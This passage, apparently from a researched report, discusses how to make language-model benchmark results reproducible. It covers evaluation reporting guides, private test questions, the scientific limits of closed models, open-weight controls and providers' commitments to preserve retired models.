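Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of the draft's practices in detail. The draft recommends that evaluators document test settings, track results, share details of the evaluation, and consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages. It discusses how much scores depend on prompts and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in prompt format. It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

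The Princeton researchers support these practices but want NIST to give more weight to reliability. The draft treats the number of attempts at each question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a model's average score does not show whether it fails on the same tasks each time.

Suppose two agents each complete an average of 70 out of 100 tasks per run. One always completes the same 70 tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. Over five runs, the first would complete 70 tasks all five times, and the second only about 17, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. The researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also recommend rewording the instructions to see whether the score changes, and reporting how much each task's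 result varies between runs.

The international guide is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The network that published it has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its advice covers most of what a second team would need:

- **Prompts:** keep the templates, and record every change made during development, the reason for it and its effect on the score.
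- **Versions:** record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the evaluation code, and number the versions of the evaluation itself.
- **Settings:** document and justify the temperature and other sampling settings, and record the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safety filters were on.
- **Outputs:** keep complete logs of what the model received and returned, including the logs of any model used as a judge.

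The guide recommends that evaluators keep the logs but doesn't recommend publishing them, so an evaluator could follow this advice and still leave outsiders with only a score. It also calls for a "model version" without specifying a dated snapshot, although its warning that providers may serve the same model differently is more specific than most of the checklists.

The guide recommends developing prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and computing the final score on the rest, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. This prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt because it happens to suit the test questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the split leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score and roughly doubles the standard error. A second team needs to know which questions were in each part, and the guide tells evaluators to document the split.

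The guide also recommends that evaluators check whether a provider is serving a faulty version of a model by comparing their results on a small exploratory set with published scores. It suggests two to five questions for this set, which is too few. For a model that normally gets 70% right, the standard error on five questions is about 20 percentage points, so the check would miss all but the most severe faults.

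### Reasons for withholding prompts and questions

None of these proposals requires developers to take part. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that companies may continue to omit settings for their proprietary models, but expect public comparison to create some pressure. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, project member Leshem Choshen predicts, "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light". Outsiders can add a company's scores to the database without the company's help, but they can't supply settings that only the company knows.

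Regulation may have more effect. According to the international guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. This requirement is in the code's section on safety and security, so it may not apply to every benchmark score in a product announcement.

The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that many of OpenAI's published results do not give the number of trials or explain how the company ran the test. It describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic, which explains some of these omissions, and gives the example of a test planned for ten trials in which three trials turn out to be invalid. Software that records these details during the run would help, because nobody would have to reconstruct them afterwards.

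Companies may have commercial reasons to keep a prompt secret, especially if it took months to develop or is part of a product. Dhar and colleagues accept that training data and internal design can be sensitive, but argue that companies can still report their evaluations clearly. Their card avoids most of the conflict by asking only for the prompting strategy. A company could also run the benchmark again with a simple public prompt and report both scores, so that others could try to reproduce at least one of them.

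If a company will not publish a prompt, it can publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. The converter for EleutherAI's harness already stores a hash of each prompt. Nobody could rerun the experiment from the hash, but if the company later released the prompt, readers could check that it was the original, even after the model was retired.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators share information by default, including the model version, temperature and prompts. It makes exceptions for questions about weapons or cyberattacks and for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Evaluators can share this material with developers and government institutes, and give the public a description of the dataset and, where safe, some artificial examples. These exceptions don't justify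 withholding prompts for school arithmetic or film reviews.

Published test questions can leak into the training data of later models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. A complete few-shot prompt includes the test question, so publishing every prompt reveals the whole test. Researchers can avoid this by releasing the template and the solved examples without the test questions, since the examples usually come from the training questions. For benchmarks that are already public, such as GSM8K, publishing the complete prompts reveals little new.

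For new benchmarks, ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of 800 public questions right and 72% of 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 800 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points, so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If the benchmark's creators divided the questions at random, leakage is a plausible explanation. ISED warns that keeping a small share private may not be enough, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

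An outside body can also run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary program in which NIST tests submitted models on undisclosed data. This protects the questions, but other researchers cannot rerun the test and have to trust NIST's prompts, scoring and records.

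## The case for and against using closed models in research

Even with a complete public record of an experiment, researchers cannot rerun it once the provider has retired the model. Some therefore want studies to disclose their methods and also use models whose weights anyone can keep.

### Closed models as baselines

Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, proposed a rule for reviewers of papers on language processing: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A requisite baseline is an existing system that reviewers insist authors compare with their own.

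Rogers calls a model open if anyone can download it, run it offline and share it after the developer stops offering it. The developer must also document the training data of each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if the developer has released enough code and data for others to train it again, even if that would take a supercomputer. Llama and Gemma fail this strict standard because Meta and Google release the weights but not the training data.

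Suppose a team's new method scores 70% on a benchmark and GPT-4 scores 65%. To attribute the difference to the method, the team must know that GPT-4 doesn't already use something similar. It must also rule out differences in model size, training data and luck, and make sure that neither system was trained on the test questions. Rogers argues that nobody outside OpenAI can check these things. If so, GPT-4's score shows only what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve.

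Rogers advises authors who object that they cannot ignore a better-performing closed model to claim an improvement only over the best open system. Rogers also doubts that prompting a closed model counts as building on it, since authors can only hope that their prompts will work with the next version. Chen and colleagues' results support this doubt. They tested two prompts, and the one that worked better in March 2023 did worse than the other in June.

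Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) argue in *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* that authors may use a proprietary model only if they explain why. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Spirling had earlier warned that companies might change their training data or business models at any time, and urged researchers to build open models together. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend that psychologists prioritize open models and standardize their reporting.

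ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which runs peer review for the ACL's conferences, has adopted a milder version of Rogers's rule. Under its guidelines, a reviewer's request for a comparison with a closed model is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". The guidelines explain that the model may have seen the test data and that too little is known about it. Authors can report reviews that ignore this advice. Rogers also wrote a major update to the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* in October 2024, which points the people overseeing reviewers to the new instructions.

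The guidance limits what reviewers can demand, but authors remain free to use closed models.

### Three threats to an inference

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other conference or journal policy on studying closed models. They try to work out which scientific conclusions such models can support. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. With an open-weight model, researchers can calculate the probability of every possible next token. They describe three problems with closed models.

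A past result helps predict a model's behaviour only if the model's name still refers to the same system. Updates and retirements break this link, and undisclosed changes in hardware or compression can too. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice*, a group of scientists reports that it could not reproduce its own initial results while revising a paper. The group thinks changes by the provider were the likely cause.

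A reply from a commercial product may depend on a hidden system prompt, a safety filter, a web search or a calculator as well as a language model, which can make it hard to attribute a result to the model. If product A beats product B by ten points on arithmetic but passes its sums to a calculator, researchers cannot tell from the scores which language model is better at arithmetic. They can run an open-weight model without these additions.

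Some research questions require token probabilities that a model's generated text does not reveal. In one test, a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something instead. A researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves", which would work, a higher probability than "water", which would not. The model's continuation may contain neither word. Asking it to choose between them changes the task and tends to favour larger models with more fine-tuning. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that returns the probability of any token a researcher chooses.

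The table gives their conclusions for different research aims:

| Aim | Is a closed model enough? | Problems to solve first | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | None | Yes |
| Generate a solution that others can check | Yes | None | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle | Versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
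| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | All three | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Not applicable | Sometimes |

A few-shot benchmark score belongs in the third row. Comparing two prompts on one product is somewhat safer than comparing two products, because any hidden components are present for both prompts. If the researcher runs both prompts at the same time, the difference between the scores is valid for that product. The difference is harder to explain, since one prompt may have triggered a hidden component that the other did not.

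Michaelov and colleagues also offer a sample checklist for conferences. Its guidance generally does not count an API-only model as stable unless the provider guarantees that the whole system will stay the same. The checklist treats stability as all or nothing, but the evidence suggests that it varies by degree. The log parsing study named a dated snapshot, and 25 of its 32 scores matched in new runs. Monitoring of OpenAI's API in 2025 found no changes in more than four months. A dated snapshot is therefore a reasonable basis for claims about the near future, but not for claims that other researchers need to test years later.

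Even with open weights, researchers often cannot check whether a model has already seen the test questions, because most developers do not publish their training data. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how this could mislead psychologists, who use language models to estimate how much of human performance the patterns in text can explain. A model that had seen the test would do too well, and psychologists might wrongly conclude that people need only those patterns to do the task. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are among the few model families with published training data.

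### Dated observations and general claims

In the hotel-review record from an earlier section, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 scored 91.2% on March 11 and 12, 2024. This result could only have come from testing the product itself, and it remained true after OpenAI retired the model. Someone choosing between products, or auditing one that employers use, needs dated observations like this.

Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a system has reached a certain level of performance, to study how people interact with popular chatbots, or to document a harmful output. Rogers also considers independent analysis of commercial systems necessary.

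A closed model is also acceptable if readers can check its output without the model, as they can with a mathematical proof. In *Don't black box your research*, an editorial in *Patterns*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026) report a similar distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues. A model is "off" the data path if, for example, it writes analysis code that the researchers then keep. Validating and archiving that code may be enough for others to reproduce the study. A model is "on" the path if the data pass through it each time the analysis runs, as is always the case for the model under test in a benchmark.

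Even a dated observation is easy to overinterpret. Rogers gives the example of reports that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. This seems surprising for a language model, but less so if its training data contained many chess games. What we can conclude about its abilities therefore depends on data that only OpenAI can inspect.

"Step-by-step prompting improves reasoning" is a different kind of claim, because it is meant to hold across models. Suppose researchers test k models on n questions each and average the gains. If the models are independent, the variance of that average is roughly

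τ²/k + σ²/(k × n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between models and σ is that of the difference between the two prompts on a single question. Adding questions reduces only the second term. To reduce the first, researchers have to test more models.

In Chen and colleagues' prime-number test, step-by-step prompting changed the accuracy of the four GPT snapshots by +24.4, +0.1, −0.9 and +15.8 points. The average gain is 9.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.4 and a standard error of 12.4 / √4 ≈ 6.2. Each snapshot answered 1,000 questions, but because there are only four snapshots, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −10 to +30 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since all four snapshots came from one company.

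Open-weight models are good for testing general claims because there are many of them, from different developers, and other teams can rerun the same ones. But results from a few small open-weight models don't establish that a method works for the largest commercial ones. ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers about authors who test models of one size and draw conclusions about language models in general. In such a case, a reviewer could reasonably ask the authors to narrow the claim or test a closed model too.

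### What researchers would give up

The main argument for using closed models is that they are often the strongest and most widely used, so a field that ignored them would know little about the systems people rely on. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers should not accept a closed model's superior scores at face value, because the comparison is unreliable. This is persuasive for small differences, but if a closed model scored 95% on newly written questions and the best open one scored 60%, an unannounced update would be unlikely to explain the gap.

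However, a closed model is not always the best choice for a task. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared models on three sets of human-labelled political texts. GPT-5.5 did best on one set. RoBERTa, a small open model that they had trained on labelled examples, did best on another and matched the best of the larger models on the third.

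Their results also show that a reproducible answer can be wrong. In one analysis, they used the labels to estimate whether Republican or Democratic legislators in the United States posted more uncivil tweets. Human labels gave a negative coefficient for Republicans, meaning less incivility, but labels from all ten combinations of language model and prompt gave a positive one, and eight of the ten were statistically significant. The ten included both open-weight and closed models. Keeping a model's weights would let other researchers reproduce the wrong sign, which at least makes the error easier to study.

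Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that critics often hold language models to a higher standard than people. Nobody can hire the same crowd workers again in the same state of mind, yet social scientists accept crowd labels if new workers give similar results. The pair describe an experiment by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) that repeated labelling tasks over several months. Most of the language models varied more than the crowd workers, but a version of Llama running on the researchers' own machine varied less. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera consider the comparison lopsided because it compared several models with a single pool of workers.

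Some researchers propose counting a replication as successful if its result falls within a margin fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. This test is more realistic than expecting identical text, but it makes noisy studies easier to replicate than precise ones. It also requires access to the model. For their own field, they recommend using several open-weight models, with a commercial one as an optional last comparison.

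Open-weight models also take more work. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they can be hard to set up and may need graphics chips that many academic groups lack. Groups can rent the chips instead, which Timoneda and Vallejo Vera say usually costs $0.50 to $1.50 an hour for the models and tasks in their book. Michaelov and colleagues also suggest cheap hosting services, which they say solve the versioning problem, but 34 of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring affected open-weight models at such hosts.

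Compression can make a large model affordable to run. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 from about 1.3 terabytes to 340 gigabytes. The compressed model may give different answers, so a paper has to report which version it used. Scores also vary with the software that runs the model. But researchers who run a model themselves can record the version and the software and archive the exact files, while customers of a closed model cannot.

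### Testing an open-weight model alongside

A common compromise is to let researchers use a closed model if they run the same experiment on an open one. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (2024) recommends this for software engineering. If using an open model throughout a study is too much work, researchers should at least report an initial benchmark with open models. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that studies using proprietary models include at least one open baseline, and that studies using open models fix the versions and preserve the whole software environment.

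The open model's most useful role may be as a control. Suppose a paper reports scores for a hosted model and for an open-weight model whose files the authors have archived. The provider then retires the hosted model. A second team has to rebuild the prompt and use a newer snapshot, but it can run the same open-weight files. With invented scores, two possible outcomes are:

| Model | Published | Second team, outcome 1 | Second team, outcome 2 |
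|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, newer snapshot for the second team | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Archived open-weight model | 55% | 54% | 46% |

In the first outcome, the rebuilt prompt gets almost the published score on the archived model, so the new snapshot is probably responsible for most of the 10-point drop. In the second, the archived model loses nine points although its weights are the same, so the team should look for a difference in its prompt, scoring or software before blaming the provider. If Zhou and colleagues had also published MetaRAG and baseline scores for an archived model, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková could have checked their rebuilt baselines this way.

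The control cannot measure the provider's share exactly, because a prompt change may affect the two models differently. It also fails if the open model is too weak for the task. A model that scores 25% on four-option questions is already at chance, so a mistake in the rebuilt prompt would hardly lower its score.

Ranking an open model against closed ones requires more care than using it as a control. If researchers develop a prompt on GPT-5 and use it unchanged on an open model, they may make the open model look worse than it is. This doesn't matter for a control, as long as the team reproducing the result can use the same prompt.

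### Keeping old snapshots available

Providers could solve much of the problem by keeping old models available to researchers. Rogers considered this in 2023 but saw little incentive for companies to do it. Withdrawing old versions gives attackers fewer targets and saves companies from maintaining outdated systems.

Michaelov and colleagues set three conditions for solving the versioning problem with a closed model. The provider must let users choose an exact version, commit to keeping it available for a reasonable period, and give users reason to trust that it will do both. They know of no provider that meets all three. OpenAI's dated snapshots partly meet the first two, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights behind a snapshot's name.

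Anthropic has made the most explicit commitment to preserving models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The reasons given include limits on research into past models, user attachment, safety and the possible welfare of the models. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything other AI labs had done, but that access to older models still needed a practical solution.

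Preserved weights help outside researchers only if they can query the model. Anthropic has allowed this for one retired model so far, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users on its website and by request on its API. Anthropic intends to approve requests "liberally", but researchers still depend on its approval, as they did on OpenAI's when it offered continued access to Codex in 2023. Anthropic has not said how long access will last, and it has made no similar commitment for its other models.

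Anthropic cites cost, which it says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. That applies to models that must always be available. Researchers repeating a benchmark can wait, so a provider could collect their requests and load each old model for a few days a year. Anthropic doesn't mention such a service in either of its announcements.
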